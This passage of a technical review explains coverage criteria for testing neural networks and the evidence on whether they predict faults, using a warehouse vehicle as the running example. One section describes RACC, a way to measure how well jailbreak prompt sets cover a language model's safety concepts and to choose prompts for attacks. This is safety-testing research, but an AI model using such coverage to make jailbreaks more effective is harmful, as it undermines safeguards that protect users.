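P and S switch off, while Q stays on and R stays off. The two tests therefore cover the pair of P and S. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that P independently affects S.

S switched off because Q's output rose from 0 to 2, not because P's output changed. S's total is twice P's output, minus seven times Q's output, plus R's output, so the rise in Q's output subtracted 14. If only P had changed, S's total would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, and S would have stayed on. A neuron's value can change a great deal while the neuron stays on. Ordinary MC/DC avoids this problem because its conditions are either true or false, so a condition that doesn't switch hasn't changed.

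Sun and colleagues define three more criteria that account for such changes of value. Value-sign coverage requires the condition neuron's value to change significantly and the decision neuron to switch, while no neuron in the condition layer switches. Sign-value coverage requires the condition neuron to switch and the decision neuron to change value significantly without switching. Value-value coverage requires both values to change significantly without either neuron switching. The tester has to define "significant". For the decision neuron, Sun and colleagues used at least a twofold change in their sign-value experiments and a fivefold change for value-value.

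These criteria produce long lists of neuron pairs to test. There are 16 pairs between two neighbouring layers of four neurons, and a million between two layers of 1,000. To shorten the list, Sun and colleagues sometimes kept only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron.

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. A decision neuron that switches between two tests must have been on in one of them, so a test set that covers every pair also activates every neuron. The four criteria can give very different results. When Usman and colleagues applied them to LeNet-1, using groups of neurons to keep the number of pairs manageable, the same 10,000 images gave 5.77% sign-sign coverage and 100% value-value coverage.

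### Paths through the network

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC* (short for neuron path coverage), argue that a useful measure should concentrate on the neurons that determine the network's answer. To find those neurons, they take the network's score for its chosen answer, such as "person", and work backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer. A neuron's share, which can be negative, is its relevance. The relevances in each layer add up to the original score.

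Xie and colleagues build a critical set for each layer by adding neurons, starting with the most relevant, until their combined relevance exceeds a chosen fraction of the score. The critical sets of all the layers make up the picture's path.

One way to test whether these paths matter is to set neurons to zero. In one network trained on small colour pictures, the paths contained an average of 17.9% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the network's answer for every training picture, while setting all the others to zero changed it for only 0.1%. The paths were much less selective in another network, trained on larger photographs, where the same parameter setting selected 65.9% of the neurons and setting the rest to zero still changed 13.2% of the answers.

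To turn paths into obligations, Xie and colleagues compute the path of every training picture, sort the paths for each answer into clusters, and merge each cluster into one typical path. They then compare a test picture's path with each typical path for the same answer, layer by layer:

similarity = neurons in both paths ÷ neurons in either path

If the test picture's critical neurons are A and D and the typical path contains A and B, the similarity is one third. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets, and the test picture covers the bucket that contains its similarity. Structure-based path coverage is the share of buckets covered across all answers, clusters and layers. A second version replaces the similarity with the distance between the test picture's activations along the path and those of the closest training picture in the cluster.

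The total number of buckets is easy to calculate, but some may be impossible to reach. A layer of four neurons allows only six similarities above zero: ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾ and 1. With the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues used, coverage of that layer could never exceed 3%. Larger layers allow many more values, but a tester still doesn't know the maximum coverage. The tester must also choose the fraction of the score, the number of clusters, the rule for merging paths and the number of buckets. Xie and colleagues propose setting the first three with the same silencing test.

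### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that counting neurons discards information about individual pictures. Boundary coverage, for example, records that a neuron exceeded its training range but not by how much. They instead score each picture by how much the network's activity on it differs from its activity on the training data.

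The method starts with the activation trace, which is the list of activations a picture produces. The hooded worker's trace in the four-neuron layer is (0.85, 0.25, 0.35, 1.20). The method includes two ways to score a trace.

Likelihood-based surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new trace. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

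Distance-based surprise is for networks that sort inputs into classes. It divides one distance by another:

surprise = distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class ÷ distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class

Suppose the network classifies the hooded worker as a person, and the nearest "person" trace from training is (0.85, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60). The worker's trace differs from it only at D, by 0.60. If the "no person" trace nearest to that training trace is 0.80 away from it, the surprise is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75.

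Surprise coverage applies to a whole test set. The tester chooses an upper bound, divides the range from 0 to that bound into buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one picture's surprise score. Suppose a test set has three pictures, two scoring 0.30 and 0.45 and the third scoring between 0.5 and 1. With an upper bound of 2 and four equal buckets, the scores fall into two buckets, so coverage is 50%. Lowering the bound to 1 without changing the bucket width leaves only those two buckets, and coverage rises to 100%.

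The measure needs an upper bound on surprise because a picture can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo point out that very surprising pictures may also be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals. They recommend a test set that ranges from familiar pictures to quite unfamiliar ones. They also note that each picture fills only one bucket, whereas one test of ordinary software can cover many branches.

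### A measure without thresholds

Most of the measures described so far require someone to choose a setting, such as a threshold, a number of sections or an upper bound, and Yuan and colleagues tried to remove those choices. They also object to treating neurons like separate statements in a program, because a neuron below the threshold can still influence the network's output, and the activations of neurons in the same layer tend to rise and fall together.

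Neural Coverage (NLC), presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, is meant to satisfy eight requirements that its designers list for a better coverage measure. Such a measure should describe activations as continuous values, and capture the correlations between neurons, the distribution of their outputs and the density of that distribution. It should also be able to use training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, update with little computation after each test and need no settings.

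NLC starts with variance, the average squared distance of a neuron's activations from their mean. For two neurons, it uses covariance, which multiplies their distances from their means on each test and averages the results. Covariance is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of *m* neurons, the score is:

layer score = sum of the absolute covariances of all ordered pairs of neurons ÷ *m*²

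Each neuron's pairing with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layer scores.

In the four-neuron example, the variances add up to 0.357. The absolute covariances of the six pairs of different neurons add up to 0.224, and each counts twice because the formula includes both A with B and B with A. The layer score is therefore (0.357 + 0.448) ÷ 16, or about 0.05. The calculation doesn't require a threshold, but a tester can't tell from the score whether three pictures are nearly enough or far too few.

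### Why critics say NLC does not measure coverage

The NLC score can fall when new activations are added, as in the opening section's example, where adding +5 and −5 to +10 and −10 lowers it from 100 to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues therefore update the score only when it rises, and they suggest that exploration is nearly complete once it stops rising.

If a coverage score measures the variance of a network's activations, a level score is weak evidence that the tests have covered the range of activations. After activations of +10 and −10, no activation between those values can raise the variance. The score would level off after two tests, even if the network had never produced any activation in between.

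Ignoring decreases also makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect using three common image networks and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. For each combination, they shuffled the same test set 20 times and recalculated NLC. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

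Kim and colleagues also object that NLC has no maximum. By their account, Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should simply try to increase NLC. That may be enough for a program that generates new tests and has to select which ones to keep. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful there, apart from the problem of falling scores, but say that developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

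Adding up the layers also lets a layer with large activations dominate the score. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, its covariances are a hundred times as large, even if the tests vary both layers equally relative to their normal values. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. A test set could therefore explore the other layers much more thoroughly with hardly any effect on the score.

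Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped to develop surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC. In their view, surprise adequacy isn't a coverage criterion by itself because, like NLC, it is unbounded. Only the version with an upper bound and buckets qualifies, they say.

### Proposed repairs

Kim and colleagues also criticise the way NLC reduces all the covariances to a single sum. In their example, three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one case, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 is unrelated to both. NLC gives both cases the same score, although the neurons are related in different ways.

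They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances. The determinant measures how much space the activations spread through, taking correlations into account. It is 56 for the case with two linked pairs and 48 for the case with one, so it distinguishes them.

The determinant takes a lot of computation for large layers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve NLC's basic problems. For a single neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it still falls from 100 to 62.5 in their example. It also has no maximum. The determinant is always zero when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, so the three pictures in the four-neuron example would score zero, however different they were. A single neuron whose output never changes would also reduce the whole layer's score to zero.

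Reporting coverage separately for each layer would keep the last layer's result from hiding the others, and developers could concentrate on the layers they consider important. But if one test set scores higher on an early layer and another scores higher on a late layer, neither set is better overall.

Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure could avoid both falling scores and dependence on order, perhaps by measuring the volume of activations reached. For a single neuron, the distance between its lowest and highest activation would work. Activations of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding +5 and −5 leaves it at 20, in any order. Such a measure could be hard to compute for many neurons, and it wouldn't naturally produce a percentage. A percentage requires deciding where the range ends, and counting regions also requires deciding how finely to divide it. NLC's designers wanted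 to avoid these choices.

### Internal states and real situations

All these measures describe states the network reached, and those states may not correspond to the situations a tester cares about. Two nearly identical pictures of the same worker can cover different obligations. Random noise can also cover obligations, although the vehicle will never encounter such input in an aisle.

The reverse case is more dangerous. A camera network might respond so weakly to a hooded worker that its activations are almost the same as for an empty aisle. If the tests already include an empty aisle, the picture of the worker adds almost nothing to neuron, multisection or boundary coverage. Surprise is also low, because the network classifies the picture as "no person" and the method compares it with training pictures in that class. The measures would therefore rate the picture as a near-duplicate, even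 though the vehicle would drive into the worker.

Uncovered obligations are also hard to act on. A tester who sees an uncovered branch that begins "if floor_slippery" knows to try a slippery floor. In the four-neuron example, the missing obligation might be an activation of C between 0.6 and 0.7. Software can search for it by repeatedly adjusting a picture's pixels to raise C, as Pei and colleagues' tool does to activate neurons. But the tester can't tell from the number what to photograph in the warehouse.

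## Whether coverage predicts that faults will be found

A tester might accept hard-to-interpret obligations if meeting more of them exposed more faults. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether higher coverage of a network's internal activity does expose more faults. Most found a weak connection or none, but they asked different questions and counted different things as faults.

### What a criterion has to predict

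A coverage criterion is valid in Goodenough and Gerhart's sense if, for each error in a program, some test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it. The tester's own set may still miss the error. Experimenters use a more useful definition, in which a valid criterion predicts fault detection, so test sets with higher coverage usually find more faults.

Comparing the definitions of coverage criteria can't settle whether coverage predicts that faults will be found. One criterion subsumes another if every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, as branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees the subsuming criterion detects more faults, and that experiments have been inconclusive. They also expect most criteria for neural networks not to subsume one another.

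Experiments have to account for the size of the test set. Suppose one set contains 100 pictures of the warehouse, and another contains the same 100 plus 900 more. The larger set meets at least as many obligations and reveals at least as many faults. Coverage and the number of faults found can therefore rise together even if meeting the extra obligations has nothing to do with finding the extra faults.

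Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that earlier experiments had overlooked how adding inputs of any kind can raise coverage. The designers of several criteria had added adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network answer wrongly, and had taken the rise in coverage as evidence that their criteria respond to faults. Chen and colleagues started with 5,000 colour images that gave 58.53% *k*-multisection coverage of one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

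Coverage could also predict faults without helping a program search for them. Sets of pictures with high coverage might reveal more faults because the people taking them visited more of the warehouse. A program that raises coverage by adding noise to old pictures would not get that benefit. Conversely, coverage might differ little between good and bad test sets but still help a program that makes thousands of small choices about which test to alter next.

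### What counts as a fault

Most experiments count adversarial inputs. For the warehouse vehicle, one might be a picture of a worker, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that the camera network classifies as an empty aisle. An ordinary misclassification involves an unaltered picture, such as one of a hooded worker whom the network misses. A training defect is a mistake in how developers built the network, such as wrong labels, a badly chosen setting or a bug in the training code.

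The number of faults found depends on what counts as a fault. A network might misclassify 300 pictures of hooded workers because its training pictures contained no hoods, and fixing that one defect could correct all 300 errors. The number of adversarial inputs depends heavily on the attack, because software can construct them from pictures that the network classified correctly.

Kim and colleagues observe that coverage research has concentrated on adversarial inputs and hardly examined other faults. Developers use the word "fault" more broadly, to include coding mistakes and unsuitable training settings. A coverage criterion that responds to adversarial inputs may therefore be of little use for the faults that most concern developers.

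### Early studies of image networks

In 2019, Li and colleagues found adversarial inputs throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's activity, according to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019). If failures occur almost everywhere, a test that reaches a new region is not necessarily more likely to fail than another test in one already covered.

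Dong and colleagues examined whether networks with higher coverage are more robust, meaning that an input has to change more before the network's answer changes. They trained 25 networks of various designs to recognise handwritten digits or colour images. They then retrained each one with adversarial inputs from three attack methods in turn, giving 100 networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

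Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with an estimate of the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. One boundary measure had a weak positive correlation on the colour images. When retraining with adversarial inputs made a network more robust, the size of the improvement was generally unrelated to how much those inputs had raised coverage.

Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test images on every network of a given kind, so they were comparing networks rather than test sets. Their results are evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but don't establish whether one test set finds more faults than another.

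In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 2,095 test sets for eight networks. They created the test sets by altering sets of 100 images with two attack methods. To increase neuron coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewards more even activity within a layer. They measured fault detection by the share of images that fooled the network.

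Of the 64 results, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and fault detection, defined as a coefficient of at least 0.7. The correlation was negative in 33 results, although often weak. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64.

Part of this result follows from the method. Attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average when Harel-Canada and colleagues gave the added term no weight, and on 35% at the largest weight. An attack optimized for two goals can be expected to do worse on one as the other gets more weight. The experiment is good evidence that forcing neuron coverage up is a poor way to generate tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that people collect in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage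 useless.

Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size. They used nine pairs of dataset and network, including networks for image classification, speech and steering. For each pair and attack method, they assembled 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They checked whether coverage correlated with the share of inputs that were adversarial and with the share that the network got wrong.

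The five criteria that count neurons or sections of their ranges generally showed no moderate or strong positive correlation with either. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation for more than half of the pairs. But Chen and colleagues found no guidance for choosing its bounds on surprise. They followed the advice of the measure's designers and used the highest and lowest surprise among all the test inputs, values that a team still collecting tests doesn't yet have.

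### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried measuring the variety of the test images without looking inside the network under test. They run each image through VGG-16, an existing network trained on a large collection of photographs, and record the values in one of its late layers. These values, or features, describe things such as shapes and colours. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, they calculate:

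geometric diversity = determinant of *V* × *V*ᵀ

*V* is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, and *V*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The result is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, which for two images is the squared area of a parallelogram. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first, the diversity is 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0.

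The researchers also grouped misclassified images that had similar features and were misclassified in similar ways, and counted each group as one fault. A test set with 300 near-identical failures therefore counts as finding far fewer faults than one with failures of many kinds.

Across four image collections and five networks, subsets of images with greater geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults. The coverage criteria correlated with neither faults nor diversity on natural images. Geometric diversity was also faster to calculate, and a tester can use it when a supplier won't disclose a network's weights or training data.

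Using VGG-16 could help where the camera network responds to a hooded worker almost as it does to an empty aisle, because VGG-16 might still detect the person. However, the method's success may partly result from how the faults are grouped. The groups also depend on image features, so a test set with diverse features has a good chance of reaching several groups.

Geometric diversity doesn't have the properties of a coverage criterion either, because adding an image can lower the score. Adding a third image to two others multiplies the score by the squared distance from the third image's features to the plane through the origin and the features of the first two. If that distance is 0.5, the score falls to a quarter of its previous value. The score is also zero whenever a set contains more images than features. It is useful for choosing between sets of the same size, but testers can't use it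 to decide when to stop.

### Evidence from language models

The early studies used mostly image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated several of those tests on transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models. Measuring internal activity requires access to a model's weights, so they used openly available models, including BERT, T5 and Llama. The largest had seven billion parameters.

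To separate the effect of errors from the effect of extra tests, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made 5,000 noisy versions that left the model's answer unchanged and 5,000 erroneous versions that made it wrong. In a task where the model decided whether two questions were equivalent, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

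The following table gives the average rise in coverage, in percentage points, for models of the kind that includes Llama.

| Criterion | Noisy texts added | Erroneous texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Ren and colleagues report that erroneous texts raised coverage by an average of only 0.32% more than noisy texts across all the models and criteria. A calculation elsewhere in their results gives 0.28%. Neither average means much by itself, because both include NLC scores, which are not percentages. But the individual results also show little difference between the two kinds of text. A tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether the new texts contain 5,000 errors or none.

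Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and the erroneous texts had a statistically significant advantage on most of the criteria that count neurons. These criteria therefore respond to errors, but the response is too weak to be of much practical use. NLC fell on average whether the researchers added noisy or erroneous texts.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 varied texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample, one of the same size and one larger. They expected the varied texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller altered set the lowest. They report this order in 26 of 33 combinations of classification model and criterion, although the printed scores for one of the 26 do not follow it. For models that generate text, the order held in 18 of 22 combinations. In some combinations the order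 failed because the threshold was so low that all three sets reached 100% coverage.

Another comparison tested whether coverage reflects the balance between categories. In 30 of 33 combinations, coverage rose from 2,500 texts in one category to 5,000 in the same category, and rose again with 5,000 divided between two categories. The first step tests only the effect of size, while the second tests balance because it adds a category without adding texts. If the texts already have labels, a tester can check balance much more easily by counting the texts in each category. Coverage might be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label first.

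Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a test generator, which altered texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage without producing an error, the generator kept it to alter again. The researchers counted how many of 10,000 generated texts changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts | Reported time for coverage guidance |
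|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 percentage points. The three criteria together added 4.56 points, or 29% more adversarial texts than random alteration produced. So a criterion that hardly distinguishes erroneous texts from noisy ones can still improve a long search.

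Ren and colleagues give no running time for the unguided program, so it is unclear whether it would have found as many errors as the guided one in the same time. The guided program could also alter a text that it had already altered, whereas the description of the unguided one mentions only alterations to the original texts. If the unguided program altered only those, some of the gain may come from accumulated changes, and an unguided program that kept altered texts at random would be a better comparison.

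### Coverage of safety concepts

Tests of a language model's safety often use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make the model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. A set of 1,000 such prompts may contain many rewordings of the same few requests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose representation-aware coverage criteria (*RACC*) to measure how much of the subject a set of prompts covers.

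They argue that ordinary neuron criteria are unsuitable because most of a model's activity has nothing to do with safety. A harmless question about cooking can activate new neurons without testing any safeguard. In their view, coverage should increase when a prompt effectively triggers harmful behaviour, but not when a prompt is harmless or only rewords an earlier request.

RACC starts with a small set of harmful prompts, called a calibration set. It records the model's activity in one layer for each prompt and subtracts the average. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which this activity varies most. Wei and colleagues treat these directions as safety concepts. For each new prompt, they calculate how strongly it activates each concept:

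concept activation = *v* · (*h* − *μ*)

*h* is the list of activations for the new prompt, *μ* is the calibration average, and *v* is the direction of the concept. For example, if *h* − *μ* is (3, 1) and two concepts have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), their activations are 2.6 and 1.8. Six criteria then measure how well a set of prompts covers the concepts, individually or in combination.

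Wei and colleagues report that RACC, unlike the neuron criteria, is higher for sets of effective jailbreaks and increases little when redundant or harmless prompts are added. They also used it to choose which prompts to test first and which to use in attacks.

This addresses one weakness of neuron coverage by limiting the list to activity that is likely to matter. But the list depends on the calibration set. If that set contains no prompts about fraud, the directions may not represent fraud well, and high coverage would not reveal the omission. The directions also have no names, so a tester may have to read many prompts to work out what an uncovered direction represents.

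RACC does not count harmless prompts, so it is also unsuitable for checking whether a model refuses reasonable requests. It is designed to give effective jailbreaks higher scores, so its result combines how many kinds of harmful request a test set includes with how successful the attacks are. A set of polite, direct requests might cover every kind of harm and still score poorly.

### Coverage and fault detection as separate goals

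Because coverage and fault detection are separate measures, Kim and colleagues object to judging one by the other. They criticize experiments in which Yuan and colleagues, who designed NLC, assumed that a good criterion should score adversarial images higher than an ordinary test set.

The objection is sound for that comparison. A thousand pictures of hooded workers might produce hundreds of failures at the warehouse, but they would not test pallets, oil spills or empty aisles. The objection also applies to part of Chen and colleagues' study. If every input in a test set is adversarial, that is no reason to expect the set to cover more of the network's activity than a mixed set of the same size.

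However, the objection does not justify using the criteria. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the main goal of coverage as ensuring that a test set can detect all or most faults that might otherwise appear in use. If raising coverage doesn't help with that, a tester has little reason to raise it. The objection also doesn't explain Aghababaeyan and colleagues' results. They counted groups of failures, so a narrow set of similar failures would not have scored well, and coverage still did not correlate with the count.

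Kim and colleagues also question the assumption, made by both Yuan's group and Ren's, that altered copies of a few inputs form a less diverse test set. They chose 100 varied images from a standard collection of 10,000 and made many noisy copies of them. They measured how far the network's average pattern of activity on the copies differed from its average pattern on the full collection, with zero meaning no difference. The copies of varied images scored 0.00008, while copies of 100 similar images scored 0.0114, more than 140 times as much.

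A hundred well-chosen images can therefore preserve most of the variety in a network's average activity. This weakens Ren and colleagues' finding that coverage tracks diversity, because the order they expected may not always be right. But an average can hide rare cases. If only three of the 10,000 images show a hooded worker, leaving them out would hardly change the average.

For a fairer comparison, Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of test sets, each containing all of the previous one. Each set is then at least as strong as the one before it, and researchers can measure how much the additions change coverage under each criterion. The additions should also be the same size, so that the number of added tests alone does not explain the changes. Ren and colleagues' comparison of noisy and erroneous texts comes close to this design, but all of its errors are adversarial.

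### Mutation testing of learned models

Mutation testing is a more direct alternative to coverage because it scores tests by the inserted faults they detect. In ordinary software, each fault is a small change to the code, such as replacing "or" with "and". For a neural network, the tester can train a new network, called a mutant, with a mistake that a developer might make. For the camera network, the mistake might be labelling some workers as "no person", leaving out part of the training data or choosing an unsuitable training setting.

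Changing the weights of a trained network directly is quicker because it avoids retraining, but the change may not resemble any mistake a developer would make.

In ordinary software, a single test detects a mutant if the original program passes it and the mutant fails. This rule doesn't work for retrained networks. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two networks trained by the same procedure can disagree about a picture, and one different answer is not evidence of a fault.

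The tester therefore has to train both versions several times and compare the results statistically. Suppose five normal networks and five mutants classify the same test set, and every mutant is less accurate than every normal network. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten networks rank lowest, so if the inserted mistake had no effect, the chance of all five mutants ranking lowest would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The tester can reasonably count the mistake as detected.

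If the two groups overlap, the verdict depends on how much evidence the tester requires. At a 5% threshold, about five out of 100 harmless mutants would appear to be detected by chance. More training runs can also turn an undetected mutant into a detected one, even if the tests don't change.

Comparing overall accuracy also means that adding tests can lower the mutation score, just as it can lower NLC. Suppose that normal networks get 90 of 100 pictures of hooded workers right and mutants get 50. The 40-point difference is easy to detect. If the tester adds 9,900 ordinary pictures on which both versions do equally well, the difference across the whole set shrinks to 0.4 points, which normal variation between training runs could easily hide. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of picture avoids this problem, but the tester has to define the kinds.

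The repeated training also takes a lot of computing time. Dong and colleagues needed 15 hours of graphics-processor time to train one large image network. At that rate, training 101 mutants five times each would take 7,575 hours.

Kim and colleagues used 101 mutants in a small experiment with DeepCrime, a tool that inserts faults of this kind. They compared ordinary test images with versions altered by adversarial methods that left the network's answers unchanged. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images make a weak test set because they cause no errors in the original network. The ordinary images detected 44 mutants and the altered ones 46.

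A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are clearly worse. Altered images that the original network still classifies correctly can reveal faults in a retrained one, perhaps because the alterations bring them closer to the point where the answer changes. Both sets missed more than half of the mutants. Some of the tests may have been weak, and some of the inserted mistakes may have had little effect on the trained network.

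The experiment did not examine whether test sets with higher coverage detect more mutants. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers make this comparison, using inserted faults until someone assembles a comprehensive collection of real ones.

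## Coverage of inputs and combinations of features

A tester can also base the list of obligations on what the vehicle meets in the warehouse. One obligation could be "a person in dim light on a wet floor", which a tester can photograph, unlike an activation between 0.6 and 0.7. The list also stays the same when the maker retrains the camera network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that small changes to a network's layers or weights can greatly change its neuron coverage.

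### Counting combinations

The tester first chooses the factors, which are the features that might affect the result, and divides each into a few values. The vehicle's obstacle tests might have five factors with four values each.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | dry | wet | oily | icy |
| Lighting | bright | dim | dark | glare |
| Load | none | light | half | full |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
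| Obstacle | pallet | person | vehicle | fallen box |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Combinatorial testing makes the list shorter by covering only combinations of *t* factors at a time:

*t*-way coverage = combinations of *t* factors' values that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of *t* factors' values

With *t* = 2, there are ten ways to choose two of the five factors and 16 combinations of values for each choice, so the list has 160 pairs. With *t* = 3, there are also ten ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations of values, so the list has 640 triples.

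A test contains ten pairs, so sixteen tests can cover all 160 if no pair appears twice. In the following set, each cell is one test, and its three numbers give the load, speed and obstacle.

| Floor | Bright | Dim | Dark | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Wet | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Oily | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Icy | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

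Each test also contains ten triples, so the sixteen tests cover 160 of the 640, or 25%. Suppose reflections cause the camera network to miss people only in dim light on a wet floor. The tests include a wet floor in dim light, a person on a wet floor and a person in dim light, but never all three together, so they miss the fault. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and 64 are enough if they are chosen well.

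There are fewer pairs of factor values to cover than full combinations, and the difference grows with the number of factors. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives the example of ten factors with five values each, which have 9,765,625 full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values.

*TestifAI* (2026), on combinations of changes to a network's input, notes that the approach assumes most failures involve only a few factors. The approach also treats tests with the same factor values as interchangeable, but a network may recognise one person in dim light and miss another in the same light.

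### Choosing factors and excluding combinations

The guarantee from pairwise coverage depends on how the tester divides the input into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows this for models that answer questions about pictures, where the tests alter both the picture and the question. Suppose there are four kinds of picture change, each at four strengths, and the same number of kinds and strengths for the question. If the tester treats "picture change" and "question change" as two factors with 16 values each, covering every pair takes 256 tests. If kind and strength are separate factors, there are four factors with four values each, and 16 tests are enough. But those 16 tests may never combine a heavily blurred picture with a badly misspelt question, because that combination involves four values and the tests are only guaranteed to cover every pair.

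Both test sets would score 100% on two-way coverage. *M$^3$-Test* compares reduced test sets by the failures they expose, counting only requests that the model handles correctly before any alteration.

Some combinations are impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid. The cold store's speed limiter prevents the warehouse vehicle from driving at 2.0 m/s on ice, which removes one pair, 12 triples and 64 full combinations from the list.

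The icy, dark test in the table is now impossible, but deleting it would lose nine possible pairs that no other test contains. Running it at a lower speed keeps six of them. The other three pair 2.0 m/s with darkness, with a light load and with a pallet, and one extra test on a dry floor covers these. Seventeen tests therefore cover the 159 possible pairs. The tester should also check the limiter itself, because the excluded combination becomes possible if the limiter fails.

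### Features learned from the data

Software can also find the features. An encoder is a neural network that reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder is a second network that approximately rebuilds the picture from them. Training the two together on the training pictures makes the encoder keep the features needed to rebuild them. As with geometric diversity, the encoder is separate from the network under test, but the tester counts combinations of features instead of calculating a volume.

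Byun and colleagues divide each of *d* latent variables into *k* ranges, with equal numbers of training pictures in each range. Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, counts full combinations:

coverage = combinations of ranges that contain a test ÷ *k*ᵈ

In a demonstration with two latent variables, each divided into ten ranges, a test set of handwritten digits that deliberately omitted 2 and 6 covered 34 of the 100 combinations. When points from the uncovered combinations were run through the decoder, some of the pictures showed the missing digits, and one showed a zero in a different style. A tester can therefore see what an uncovered combination looks like, even though the latent variables have no names.

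The number of combinations grows quickly. Byun and colleagues used seven latent variables in their main experiments, which gives 78,125 combinations with five ranges per variable and 279,936 with six. They limited test sets to 10,000 pictures, so coverage could not exceed 12.8% with five ranges or 3.6% with six.

Input distribution coverage, the method of Dola and colleagues, keeps the list manageable by using *t*-way coverage:

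1. A filter rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining picture into latent variables.
3. The method ignores latent variables that hardly change from picture to picture, and rejects pictures whose remaining values are very improbable when taken together.
4. It divides each remaining variable into ranges of equal probability and counts the *t*-way combinations in the tests.
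5. It divides that count by the number of combinations that are probable enough to count as possible.

In the worked example, the tests are four images. Three show a white shape on a black background, and the filter rejects the fourth, which is entirely black. Five useful latent variables with four ranges each give 20 obligations for *t* = 1. The three remaining images meet 11 of them (55%), and the decoder can produce two more images that cover the other nine.

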